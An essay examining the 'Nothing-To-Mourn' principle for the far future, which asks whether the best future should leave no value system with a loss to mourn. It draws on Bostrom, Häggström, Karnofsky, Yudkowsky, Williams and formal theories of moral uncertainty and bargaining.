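# Should the best future leave no value system with a loss to mourn?

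## What is the requirement, and where does it come from?

People want different things from the far future. Some want ordinary human life on Earth to continue, with its children, friendships and the places their grandparents knew. Others want the distant galaxies filled with as much happiness as possible, in whatever form yields the most. These goals conflict on Earth, since a planet run for maximum happiness would have no room for ordinary life. But across the whole reachable universe, both groups might get nearly all they want, because the first has little use for a galaxy a billion light-years away, and the second loses very little of its total by leaving out one planet, or even the whole Milky Way.

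The case suggests a general requirement that the best future should leave no value system with a loss to mourn (the no-loss requirement). A value system is a view of what makes futures better or worse, including any principles about what people must not do. Whichever value system someone holds, the best future should lack nothing whose absence they would grieve.

Nardo (2025) named this requirement the Nothing-To-Mourn Principle in *Stratified Utopia*, an essay posted on 21 October 2025 on LessWrong, a forum for essays about reasoning and the long-term future. "When we imagine the best future," Nardo writes, "no one should find that they mourn the loss of something." Nardo would mourn a future in which strange and vast projects took over the resources near Earth. But if familiar life kept the region around Earth and the strange projects took the rest, Nardo argues, no one would have a loss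 to mourn, whatever their values. Nardo offers the principle as a moral intuition and cites no earlier source for it.

### Mundane and exotic values

Nardo uses "values" broadly, to include a ranking of possible worlds, beliefs about what exists, methods of making decisions, principles that hold whatever the consequences, and opinions about how one's own values should change on reflection. So a future can conflict with a value system because of how it came about as well as what it contains.

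Nardo picks out two poles in this wide field, mundane values and exotic values. Mundane values mainly concern familiar life near Earth, within reach of ordinary cause and effect. Under them, extra resources stop adding value beyond a human scale, the near future has more weight, and it matters that people and places are made of actual matter. Exotic values concern vast, distant or unfamiliar outcomes, and may extend to cooperation with civilisations too far away ever to meet. Under them, value keeps rising in proportion to resources, all times have equal weight, and a computer simulation of the same pattern is just as good.

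The opening case works mostly because the two views value quantity differently. The first view's satisfaction grows in proportion to resources, so 99% of the universe is 99% as good for it as the whole. The second view gains little from resources beyond a small amount, so the remaining 1% can also be 99% as good for it as the whole universe.

Nardo's evidence that mundane values can be satisfied with relatively few resources is introspective. The part of Nardo that enjoys weekend parties feels no joy at the thought of a universe ten times larger, and no grief at the thought of one a tenth the size. Nardo concedes that this may mislead, because people think about the cosmos abstractly and about parties concretely, and might want more if someone offered them a real galaxy. "Mundane" and "exotic" are also rough names for the ends of a range, and many people hold values from both ends. On mundane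 grounds, Nardo objects to a scheme in which familiar life lasts a million years and then gives way everywhere to something else, so mundane values can concern the distant future even if they don't require more stars.

### What the wording leaves open

The principle refers to persons ("no one"), but it is applied to values. The difference matters because a single person can hold several value systems. Nardo's first example is a person who wants both to party at the weekend and to maximise total wellbeing. This person might be content with a future on balance even if one of their values lost badly in it. The requirement is more demanding when applied to value systems, because a gain for one of a person's values cannot make up for a loss to another.

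It also matters which futures are feasible, meaning that people could bring them about given physics and the available resources. If every feasible future leaves some value system with a loss to mourn, the principle doesn't determine which loss to accept. Nardo grants that such cases exist. In a reply to a critic under the essay, Nardo gives the example of the Temple Mount in Jerusalem. Some people would grieve if nobody ever rebuilt the ancient Temple there, but rebuilding it could mean demolishing the Al-Aqsa Mosque, which other people would grieve for. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that some genuine goods exclude one another by their nature, which would make cases like this a permanent part of ethics. The principle then works best as an ideal that futures can meet more or less closely.

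Even the friendly opening case falls slightly short of the requirement. Nardo says outright that the exotic values would prefer to have Earth too. They get 99% of what they want, but the principle asks that they mourn nothing, so whether the shortfall matters depends on whether the last 1% is worth mourning.

### Forerunners

That difficulty came up more than ten years before the principle had a name. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a superintelligent machine that discovers that morality requires the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering. If it acted on this fully, it would turn the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible, and everyone now alive would probably die. Bostrom leaned towards a compromise in which the machine would convert everything except a preserve, such as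 the Milky Way. A hundred billion galaxies would still be used to produce pleasure, and humans and other animals could thrive in the remaining one for billions of years.

Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quoted this passage and objected to it. He argues that the choice between full conversion and conversion with a preserve affects only the Milky Way, so the happiness of the other galaxies has no bearing on whether the choice is right. The preserve might hold 10²⁴ thriving beings where conversion would have produced 10⁴⁵ happier ones. He suggests that calling this a small sacrifice because it is a small fraction of the whole may be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström admits that he shares the preference for the preserve, but he disputes Bostrom's claim that it is "consistent with placing great weight on morality".

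The objection applies directly to the no-loss requirement. Even if all but a hundred-billionth of the galaxies are used to promote what a value system values, the remaining loss can be greater than all human tragedies combined if the system counts every happy being, though it is negligible as a fraction of the total.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays published two months before Nardo's, describes the same division as a bargain. In a passage that Nardo quotes, most people hold common-sense moral views and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing. The first group makes the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, the second takes all the other accessible galaxies, and each gets a future very close to the best it could have had. That standard is easier to meet than leaving nothing to mourn. The engineer Eric Drexler had earlier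 proposed a still easier one, which was to aim for futures that a broad range of parties would strongly prefer to the present. Everyone could prefer such a future to the present and still find it far short of what they had hoped for.

The American philosopher William James made a related argument much earlier, in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, an address published in 1891. He asks the reader to take any demand, however slight, made by any creature, however weak, and to show why it ought not to be satisfied for its own sake. He argues that the only possible proof would be to produce another creature with a conflicting demand. If he is right, only a conflict can excuse leaving a demand unmet, and that excuse no longer holds wherever people have the space and resources to remove the conflict.

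James stops short of the no-loss requirement. He holds that a desire binds "to the extent of its amount", so a large demand may outweigh a small one, which the requirement does not allow. Another passage in the same address comes closer. James imagines millions of people kept permanently happy on condition that a single lost soul lives a life of lonely torture. He expects his audience to feel at once that accepting this bargain would be hideous, however great the happiness it offered.

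### Why pictures of utopia put people off

The question of whether everyone could be satisfied arises in practice because most attempts to describe an ideal world have long repelled most of their readers. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, gathered descriptions of utopia from books, added some of his own, and had several hundred people rate the most appealing ones. He reports in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that none reached an average of 4 on a 5-point scale.

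Karnofsky attributes this to three faults. Utopias sound dull, because they leave out the struggle and friction that give people much of their satisfaction and many of their friendships. They sound homogeneous, because a detailed picture has to show a particular way of living, and any one way appeals to only a few people. They sound alien, because they lack many things that people value in their present lives but could not name. His example is *Walden Two*, a novel about a planned community with a four-hour working day and long hours free for music and tennis. Each feature sounds like an improvement, but together they make him think of fake smiles and a vague pressure not to complain.

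Individual features scored much higher than complete visions of utopia. Karnofsky notes in *Visualizing Utopia* that "no one goes hungry", the absence of violent conflict and the absence of discrimination by race or gender each scored at least 4.5. People apparently agree on many evils to abolish but disagree about how people should live afterward. The highest-scoring complete vision was one in which everyone is free to do as they like as long as they leave others alone, even though the respondents leaned heavily to the political left. Karnofsky had not expected them to choose it.

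All this is modest evidence. Karnofsky ran the survey himself, and his respondents judged short paragraphs, so a low score may reflect a bad paragraph and be weak evidence about the world it describes. He thinks the problem is in the descriptions and that a wonderful future remains possible. But his complaint about homogeneity also applies to the futures themselves. One way of life imposed on everybody serves one set of values, and people who hold others will see what it lacks.

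Karnofsky then arranges utopias along a line. At the conservative end is today's world without cancer, and at the radical end everyone lives in unbroken maximum pleasure. He expects readers to find any given point either too conservative or too likely to lose parts of the present world that they value. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith names two broad kinds of vision that lie along a similar line. A concrete utopia improves familiar life, with recognisable people, better arrangements and fewer troubles. A sublime utopia is beyond what people can now understand, perhaps with minds that are no longer human in any meaningful sense. Nardo borrows both terms when dividing the cosmos into layers that grow stranger with distance from Earth.

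Either kind of future would leave some people with a loss to mourn if it filled the whole universe. A wholly sublime future would take ordinary life from the people who love it, while a wholly concrete one would leave the other side mourning the far greater good that those galaxies could have held but never did. Karnofsky's own solution is a waiting room with several doors, each opening on a different world, where people choose a door and can arrange to come back and choose again. He says that perhaps this could work for everyone, and perhaps not.

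People sometimes recoil from utopias for reasons unrelated to loss. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky imagines Benjamin Franklin dropped into the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky expects a good future to unsettle people today in the same way, because it is better. Initial disgust is therefore weak evidence that a value system has lost anything.

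### Settling without agreeing

A future can meet the no-loss requirement even if people never come to agree. In the terms of "Convergence and Compromise", one of the essays in MacAskill's series, the requirement is a kind of compromise. In the opening case, those who want galaxies full of happiness still think Earth is a waste of good matter, and those who want Earth still see no point in the galaxies, but each side has what it cares about most.

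Convergence would work differently, by changing the values that a future has to satisfy. If everyone came to share one view, a future that was best by that view would pass the test easily, unless the abandoned views still count. Yudkowsky gives a small example of how people abandon a view. As an exercise, he designed a better world meant to offend his own convictions, where people keep scientific knowledge secret so that others can have the pleasure of discovering it. He soon wondered whether getting rid of textbooks might be a good idea after all. If that world had come about, no one would have been left to mourn his old belief that scientific knowledge should be public, even though the world would not have satisfied it.

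MacAskill suspects, in another passage that Nardo quotes, that most people today would either dismiss the idea of reflecting their way to the true good or regard their idealised selves as "undesirably alien". Partial convergence could even make the requirement harder to meet, because people whose outlooks had grown closer might compete for the same resources. Nardo worries that people with mundane values might, on reflection, want more resources and start to want the distant galaxies as well.

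## What counts as a loss to a value system?

A future counts as a loss only in comparison with something else. Nardo doesn't say what the comparison should be, and the wording allows at least four baselines: the present world, the best future the value system could have had, a fair share, and the irreplaceable things that exist now. The same future can be a loss by one of these baselines but not by another.

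Suppose some pilgrims hold that one stretch of river is holy. Today the river is filthy, the pilgrims are poor, and many die before they can make the journey. Under one proposal, engineers would dam the river and flood its shrines to power a launch site for ships that would fill distant galaxies with happiness. In return, the pilgrims and their descendants would get long lives, complete freedom of worship, and clean copies of the river and shrines on twenty other worlds. The pilgrims value devout lives as well as the river itself. By their standards, the best feasible future scores 100, the present world 30, and the future with the dam 70.

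### Four baselines

Compared with the present world, the pilgrims come out 40 points ahead and have nothing to mourn. This baseline is usually the easiest to meet, but the result depends on when the comparison is made. Almost any future passes for people whose values fare badly today, because they have little left to lose. The baseline also gives people whose values fare well under present arrangements a claim to keep them, however unjust, as it would have given a slaveholder in 1850.

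The same pilgrims fall 30 points short of the best future their view could have had. The shortfall is much smaller in the friendly opening case. For illustration, Nardo sorts resources into near and far, and supposes that each side values all of its preferred kind at 100 and all of the other kind at 1. Either side could reach 101 by taking everything. If the mundane side takes everything near and the exotic side takes everything far, each scores 100, one point short of its best.

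The size of a shortfall depends on how one measures value. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the same series as MacAskill's "Convergence and Compromise", offers a test that uses gambles. It defines a eutopia as a future that achieves most of what the best achievable futures would. A eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if a coin toss between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than getting that other future for certain. The pilgrims, at 70 out of 100, would refuse the coin toss if extinction scores zero. Total utilitarians guaranteed one happy galaxy would take it, because one galaxy is a tiny fraction of what they could have had, even if it might look magnificent to anyone living in it. The essay grants that some reasonable moral views don't allow comparisons of quantity, and the test gives no answer for those views.

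Loss can also be measured against a fair share. Nardo starts bargaining from an equal division of both kinds of resource. With the numbers above, that division is worth 50.5 to each side, so each gains 49.5 when they divide resources by preference instead. If an equal division would have been worth 50 to the pilgrims, they would have a complaint about a future that scores 40, even though it is better than the present, but not about one that scores 70.

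Much then depends on what people are supposed to divide equally. If they count stars, the mundane side gets about 1%, and Nardo admits to finding something troubling in calling it fair for one value system to take the other 99%. Nardo answers that theories equating value with some easily measured quantity, such as gold, land or labour, have a poor record, and that a theory based on stars would do no better. This is convincing for galaxies the pilgrims have no use for. It helps less with the river, because the pilgrims are complaining about a particular place and a share is an amount.

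The last baseline captures that complaint by counting the destruction of anything irreplaceable that exists now as a loss. By this standard the pilgrims lose badly even though their overall score more than doubles, because a copy of the holy river could not replace the original. Nardo makes a similar point about Jerusalem, Mecca and the Ganges: simulations or equivalent sites elsewhere would not satisfy the people who hold these places sacred. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a general bias towards valuable things that already exist.

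The bias works against people who care about what does not exist yet. If nobody ever builds galaxies full of happiness, nobody has destroyed anything, so by this baseline total utilitarians have lost nothing. They would find that absurd, because they would consider the failure to create so much happiness the greatest loss in history.

"Mourn" suits destruction best, since people ordinarily mourn what has existed. But in claiming that neither side would mourn its missing 1%, Nardo compares the outcome with the best future each side could have had and allows a small shortfall. Nardo's use of the principle makes most sense if it combines these two baselines, so that the best future keeps what nothing could replace and gives each view nearly all of the rest.

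### Losses that nobody feels

Suppose the engineers replace the river with a perfect copy and never tell anyone. No pilgrim grieves, but the loss is as great as before by the pilgrims' own standards, because they value the river itself and would not accept that a successful deception had saved it.

Philosophers distinguish two parts of regret, a thought and the pain that comes with it. *The 'constitutive thought' of regret* starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's proposal that regret centres on a thought like "how much better if it had been otherwise". The paper adds that this thought counts as regret only if it also hurts. Decision theorists sometimes leave out the pain and use "regret" for a judgement alone.

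A value system can imply that another future would have been better, but only a person can feel pain at the loss. A person may never feel that pain, as in the case of the secret copy, or may feel it without judging that another future would have been better. For example, a committed utilitarian might think it right to turn Earth into hedonium and still weep over it.

If only felt losses counted, the requirement would become easier to meet as time passed. *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret* observes that it sounds strained to say we regret Caesar's assassination or the Black Death, however much we pity the victims, because we had no part or stake in these events. People living ten thousand years after the dam would probably be just as removed from what happened to the river, so the engineers could meet the requirement by waiting.

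Nardo's plans suggest that a loss can count even if the person who suffers it doesn't know about it. In the future Nardo describes, barriers stop information from travelling from the stranger outer regions of space to the familiar inner regions near Earth. The barriers protect the sense that ordinary concerns matter, but they also hide from people near Earth that others elsewhere live much better lives, at least by most measures of welfare. Nardo thinks this seems unjust, and proposes that when people in the inner regions die, they should move to an outer region if they would approve of this on reflection. Someone who believes that death should be final would stay dead. If ignorance removed the loss, this arrangement would have no injustice to correct.

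It is harder to say whether a view with no living adherents can suffer a loss. Its standards still rank some futures above others, so in one sense it can. But if every view that anyone has held or could hold counts, no future can meet the requirement that no view suffer a loss, because any future is bad by the standards of some possible view. If only the views of the living count, a ruler could meet the requirement by killing the pilgrims before building the dam.

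One solution is to count only the views that people hold at the time of the decision. The pilgrims' claim then still counts after they are gone. The choice of date is somewhat arbitrary, and it leaves out views that arise later. But some rule of this kind is necessary, since without one the people who decide the future could also decide who is left to object to it.

### Changing the mourner

The engineers could also get rid of grief less violently, without saving the river, by changing the pilgrims until they no longer care about it.

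People already do something like this to themselves without noticing. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called preferences adaptive when people stop wanting what they cannot have, through a process they neither choose nor control. He distinguished this from deliberately shaping one's own character, such as by training oneself to enjoy a simpler life. Elster was criticizing the utilitarian practice of judging a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. If those wants have shrunk to fit people's circumstances, their satisfaction is poor evidence that the circumstances are good.

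In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes women she met in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh, in India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Apparently they had felt no anger about this until a government programme led them to see their situation as bad. Nussbaum can say that they lacked something important all along, because she thinks every society should secure a list of capabilities for its members, including bodily health.

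A defender of the no-loss requirement has no such list and must judge each loss by the standards of some value system. This works for people who used to want something and have stopped, because they have lost something by their earlier standards, but it works badly for people who never learned to want it. The defender also can't object every time people adapt their desires to what is possible. Nussbaum points out that children who wish they could fly like birds eventually drop the wish, and are probably better off for it.

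*Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009), a science-fiction novella written to illustrate points about ethics and rational conduct, takes the deliberate version to an extreme. A human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own children, who are conscious and die slowly, and they regard the practice as the heart of morality. The Superhappies have abolished pain among themselves and cannot bear that it continues elsewhere. Each of the three species finds at least one of the others morally intolerable.

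The Superhappies propose that all three species change their values until they can live together, with compensation for every change. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before the young become conscious. Humans would give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. The Superhappies would learn to want more complex pleasures, make art that humans enjoy and acquire a sense of humour. To compensate the Babyeaters, the other two species would produce extra infants and eat them shortly before they become conscious. The Superhappies expect to impose the plan on the Babyeaters by force.

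In one of Yudkowsky's two endings, humanity accepts the change. A quarter of the ship's crew kill themselves when they learn the terms, and many parents on Earth kill their children and themselves. Everyone else undergoes the change, and the ship's commander lives "happily ever after". In the other ending, some of the crew blow up a star to cut off the route to Earth, although the fifteen billion people living around it have less than four hours to escape.

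The first ending meets the no-loss requirement if only the survivors' values count. They no longer want what they gave up, and the people who would have mourned most are dead. By the values humans held before the change, the ending is a catastrophe. The compensation is sincere, and the Superhappies alter themselves too, but neither restores what the earlier humans valued. So the requirement has to apply to the values people had before the change, unless the change is acceptable by those values. Otherwise anyone with enough power over other minds could meet the requirement in any future by changing what people value.

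The exception matters because people also change their values for good reasons. The humans in the story have already changed theirs. They have legalised rape and regard the old law as prudish. The few who are old enough to remember earlier times thought the future had gone wrong and nearly tried to overthrow the government. In the comments under the chapter *Interlude with the Confessor*, one reader took the legalisation as a warning, meant to be abhorrent for the same reasons as the Superhappies' plan. Another had never found the Superhappies especially abhorrent and could not see why it was evil to offer the least powerful humans an escape into a life of pleasure.

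Offering people a change they can refuse is very different from imposing one on a whole species. But even a voluntary change can end a way of life if enough people choose it, and those who refused would then have something to mourn. This leaves open how much weight a person's present values should have against the values they would reach by reflecting.

### Regret after the right choice

Even if everyone keeps their values and nobody makes a mistake, there may still be something to mourn. Bernard Williams argued for this in "Ethical Consistency" (1965), where he compared conflicts between obligations with conflicts between beliefs. Someone who decides which of two incompatible beliefs is false has no reason to keep the false one. But someone who acts on the weightier of two conflicting obligations has not discovered that the other was an illusion. Philosophers call what remains of the unmet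 obligation a moral remainder, or moral residue.

The first example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* is a mild case from Plato's *Republic*. A man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind. Socrates thinks it would be wrong to return the weapon, but he doesn't conclude that debts have no moral importance. Williams used the much worse case of Agamemnon, who kills his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail. Agamemnon may lie awake at night even if he is certain that he acted for the best.

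Williams later described a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels something that a witness would not, because he caused the death. Williams called this feeling agent-regret, and Sussman (2014) places it between remorse and a bystander's ordinary regret. As with remorse, only the person who did the thing can properly feel it, but they need not have been at fault.

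The river case can have the same structure. Suppose the dam was the right choice, because no other site would work and the happiness of whole galaxies outweighed one holy place. The pilgrims' grief would still be fitting, since they have lost what they say they have lost, and the engineers might fittingly feel agent-regret. So the best available future can still give people good reason to mourn, and their grief does not show that anyone should have chosen differently.

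Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from such feelings. Nair (2015), in *Moral dilemmas*, sets out the argument that guilt is appropriate only if a person ought to have acted otherwise. In some hard choices guilt seems appropriate whatever the person does, so it seems they ought to have done something else in every case. *How Should One Feel?* (2002), a doctoral dissertation, disputes the common assumption that guilt, remorse and regret are appropriate responses to acting in a dilemma, and argues that a truly admirable person would not feel them.

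The case for fitting grief does not depend on who wins this dispute, because the dispute is about how people should feel about their own conduct. The pilgrims did not build the dam, and they grieve for the river. Their shrines would be under water even if an admirable engineer would be untroubled by having built it.

### What a defender can say

Nardo ends the discussion of the principle with a joke in which Édith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien" echoes through every region of the cosmos. *The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret* happens to use Piaf as its example of a mistake. It argues that people who refuse to have regrets are overreacting to the danger of being paralysed by them, and that this refusal threatens their integrity over time. A civilisation might have no regrets because its members achieved everything they wanted, or because it has forgotten what it gave up.

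A defender could reply that regret needs a realistic alternative. The same paper treats it as fanciful to regret not finding Aladdin's lamp, and it may be equally fanciful for a utilitarian to regret not getting the whole universe, when other people were always going to have a claim on some of it. This reply helps only a little, because the paper allows people to regret an outcome if they can imagine a better one without wild speculation, even if they cannot see how anyone could have brought it about in practice. A utilitarian, who can easily imagine Earth full of happier beings, meets this condition, and so do the pilgrims, who remember the river.

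A better reply accepts Williams's point but uses the requirement to guide planning. Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that real moral dilemmas give people a reason to arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer of them arise. On this view, a moral remainder is bad even when the choice that left it was right, and people planning a future should look for ways to avoid it. Planners with billions of galaxies and plenty of time have far more room to avoid such choices than Agamemnon, who had one fleet and faced an angry goddess.

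Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, gives defenders of the no-loss requirement a useful model. A regulative ideal is an assumption that guides how people think and act, whether or not they can prove it true. If the no-loss requirement were treated this way, planners would approach each apparent conflict as if it had a solution, and would accept a loss only after searching hard for that solution.

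In this form, the requirement can hold even if the best future leaves people mourning. It also becomes a matter of degree, so planners need a way to compare the remaining losses and must again choose a baseline. The engineers would have to look for another launch site before flooding the shrines. If they found none, they would still have to weigh an existing river against galaxies of happiness that do not yet exist, and the ideal does not specify how much weight to give each.

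## What reasons are there to want such a future?

Looking for another launch site delays the ships, and total utilitarians would count that delay in lost happiness. Planners who accept the delay need a reason to care about losses to values they may not share. They might be unsure which values are right, think they owe other people a justification, or think that valuable things should survive because they already exist. Each reason implies a different baseline for measuring loss, so each supports a different version of the no-loss requirement. Some people also want such a future for the sake of peace, since rivals with little to mourn would have little reason to fight, but that depends on whether a settlement would last.

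### Doubt about which values are right

People sometimes have to act while unsure which value system is correct, which philosophers call moral uncertainty. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) introduces the problem with a case like that of a walker who packs a raincoat, which isn't a mistake even if the day turns out dry. Nardo argues that several ways of handling moral uncertainty lead to the division in the opening case.

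Suppose a planner is 60% confident that ordinary human life matters most and 40% confident in total utilitarianism. She can choose among three futures. In A, Earth flourishes and the other galaxies stay empty. In B, everything, including Earth, becomes happiness. In C, Earth survives and the galaxies fill with happiness. The table scores each future from 0 to 100 on both views. It lists C twice because combining the two aims might lower its scores a little or a lot.

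| Future | Ordinary-life view (60%) | Total utilitarianism (40%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Earth only | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| B: happiness only | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| C, if compromise is cheap | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| C, if compromise is costly | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Under the simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, the planner follows whichever view she is most confident in. She chooses A, and would still choose it if C scored 99 on both views. Someone with 51% confidence in exotic values would give them the whole cosmos, so this rule doesn't support dividing it, as Nardo concedes.

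Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, object that the rule depends on how people count theories. The planner's 60% might be split among Catholic, Confucian and secular versions of the ordinary-life view, at 20% each, all of which favour A. Total utilitarianism, at 40%, would then be her favourite theory, and she would have to choose B despite being 60% sure it was wrong. She could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right, which is A. But this second rule ignores how much is at stake, so it also leads her to pass over C even when C is nearly perfect on both views.

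The best-known alternative takes stakes into account. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a particular moral view. The planner multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each view by her confidence in that view, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this rule, which they call maximising expected choiceworthiness, in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), partly because it matches the standard way of handling uncertainty about facts.

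On this rule, A scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0, or 60, and B scores 40. If choosing C sacrifices little value, C scores 90 and wins easily, although it isn't the best option on either view. If choosing C sacrifices a lot, it scores only 55, and the planner should choose A, which has a value of 0 on total utilitarianism.

In general, a compromise that gives both views the same score beats A only if that score is higher than the planner's percentage confidence in the ordinary-life view. If she were 95% confident, the compromise would have to score above 95 on both views. So expected choiceworthiness supports compromise only when it requires people to give up little of what they value, and the surer they are of their values, the less they should give up.

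Choosing the highest expected score is the same as choosing the smallest expected shortfall from the best feasible future for each view, so this form of the argument uses that future as its baseline. The expected shortfall is 40 for A, 60 for B and 10 for the version of C that gives up little. But the argument weighs shortfalls against each other, so it can justify a total loss for one view.

Compromises that lose little value on either view may be rare. Forethought counts a future as near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and argues that only a narrow range of futures qualifies on most plausible moral views. One reason is that value may be the product of many factors. A future that does 90% as well as possible on each of five such factors keeps only about 59% of the possible value (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If C kept 59% on both views, the planner would still choose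 A.

Compromise can also lower expected value when resources can be divided. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine a donor, Jane, who has 60% confidence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming pills does five times as much good as a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40% confidence in a theory on which the reverse is true. Suppose she has $100 and, under each theory, a dollar to the less effective charity is worth 1 point. Giving everything to deworming has an expected score of 340, splitting the money 60–40 in favor of deworming scores 308, and giving everything to soup kitchens scores 260. Each dollar she moves to deworming adds the same amount, so to maximize her expected score she should give it everything.

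Many people feel that Jane should split her money, and Kaczmarek and colleagues treat this as evidence against maximising expected choiceworthiness. The opening case avoids this result because people who value ordinary life need so little of the universe, whereas on both of Jane's theories the last dollar matters as much as the first.

The table also assumes that a point means the same on both views. Suppose total utilitarians are right that far more is at stake, and one of their points is worth 14 of the ordinary-life view's. B's expected score rises to 560, while a version of C that sacrifices little gets 54 + 504, or 558. B now wins, which means losing Earth. This happens at any ratio above 13.5, and with a hundred billion galaxies at stake, the ratio could easily be higher. Nardo lists this among the doubts about dividing the cosmos, since exotic values might deserve more resources if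 resources devoted to them do more good.

At its extreme, this becomes what philosophers call fanaticism, where a view that someone thinks is almost certainly false determines what they do because its stakes are so high. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a woman, Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing. She still devotes nearly all her time, money and energy to relieving their possible suffering, because about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time.

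One remedy is to rescale the scores so that the best and worst options are equally far apart on every view. Another is to give every view's scores the same variance. Nardo notes that the planner should divide the cosmos under either method. But both methods assume that every view deserves an equal say before the planner weights it by her confidence, which a utilitarian may not accept. Some philosophers deny that different moral theories can share a scale at all. If a theory only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, it is hard to say how many units of happiness one forbidden act is worth.

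### Delegates and bargainers

Newberry and Ord develop an alternative, first suggested by Bostrom, that needs no common scale. The planner imagines a parliament with delegates for each view in proportion to her confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This belief gives the majority a reason to offer something to even a small minority, since the minority might win. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so an option that almost everyone opposes cannot win by luck.

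Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40 delegates who care only about human welfare, 30 who also care about vertebrates, 10 who care about all animals, and 20 who think eating pork is always wrong. Few of them would choose the curry first, but none strongly objects to it, so Newberry and Ord expect it to win. They describe a good compromise as one that leaves all parties "almost as happy as if they got their own way entirely", which is very close to the no-loss requirement.

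In the planner's parliament, 60 delegates represent ordinary life and 40 represent total utilitarianism. Without a deal, they expect a lottery between A and B, which is worth 60 to the ordinary-life delegates and 40 to the utilitarians. If C needs few resources, both sides prefer it to the lottery because it is worth 90 to each.

A costly C is harder to agree on, because it would give the ordinary-life delegates 55 when they expect 60 without a deal. But the two sides can still bargain over individual votes. Suppose all 40 utilitarians and 40 of the ordinary-life delegates vote for C, and the other 20 vote for A. The delegates believe this gives C an 80% chance and A a 20% chance, which would be worth 64 to the ordinary-life side and 44 to the utilitarians, so both gain. When the planner counts the votes, C wins with 80 out of 100.

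So the parliament can reach a compromise that expected choiceworthiness rejects, but it does so by tricking the delegates. Newberry and Ord openly stipulate that the delegates don't know how the planner will really decide. The ordinary-life delegates agreed to a 20% chance of A and end up with 55, which is less than they expected without a deal. The trick harms no one because the delegates are imaginary, but it weakens the claim that both sides had reason to accept the result.

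Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave out the voting and treat the views as parties to a negotiation, using a formula from the mathematician John Nash. The planner finds how much each view would gain from an agreement compared with the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they reach no agreement. She raises each gain to the power of her confidence in that view, multiplies the results, and picks the agreement with the highest product. With 60% and 40% confidence, the product is (first gain)^0.6 × (second gain)^0.4.

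If the disagreement point is zero for both views, A and B score nothing, while C scores 90 if it gives up little and 55 if it gives up more. If lotteries are allowed, an eight-in-nine chance of the C that scores 55 and a one-in-nine chance of A does slightly better than that C alone. If the planner were 95% confident in the ordinary-life view, the chance of that C would fall to one in nine. As confidence in one view grows, this approach gradually lowers the chance of a compromise that gives up more, whereas expected choiceworthiness rejects it all at once.

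The disagreement point could also be a lottery between A and B in proportion to the planner's confidence, as in the parliament. Then the ordinary-life view starts from 60, and the best agreement for the costly case gives C about a 79% chance and A the rest. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider both starting points and find no fact that settles the choice, because the views aren't people who could walk out of a negotiation.

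Lotteries create a more serious problem for the no-loss requirement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a donor, James, who is torn between charities for poor people and charities for animals. Their formula can recommend dividing his money, but it rates letting a suitably weighted coin toss decide which cause gets the whole sum as equally good. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss the coin. The pilgrims would be even less happy. If the engineers toss a fair coin to decide whether to build the dam, and the pilgrims lose, the river is still under water and they have everything to mourn, even though they had a fair chance beforehand.

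Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a version that relies less on lotteries. Each view starts with a share of the planner's resources equal to her confidence in it, and the views can spend their shares separately or trade when both would gain. This supports the fair-share baseline, with shares set by the planner's confidence. Jane would give 60% of her money to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens, rather than choosing between them by lottery. The approach still needs something like a lottery for choices that cannot be divided, such as whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley.

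Compromise is also easier when people settle many questions together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. Each choice comes down to a coin toss if she makes it separately, but making them together allows a trade in which she kills nobody, which matters most under common-sense morality, and gives the money to preventing extinction, which matters most under total utilitarianism.

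Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a defect, because the right answer shouldn't depend on how Jenny groups her decisions. But it helps the case for compromise about the far future, since a decision about the whole reachable universe offers more room for such exchanges than any other. Nobody could work through a decision of that size, though.

These rules remain in dispute. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which is better.

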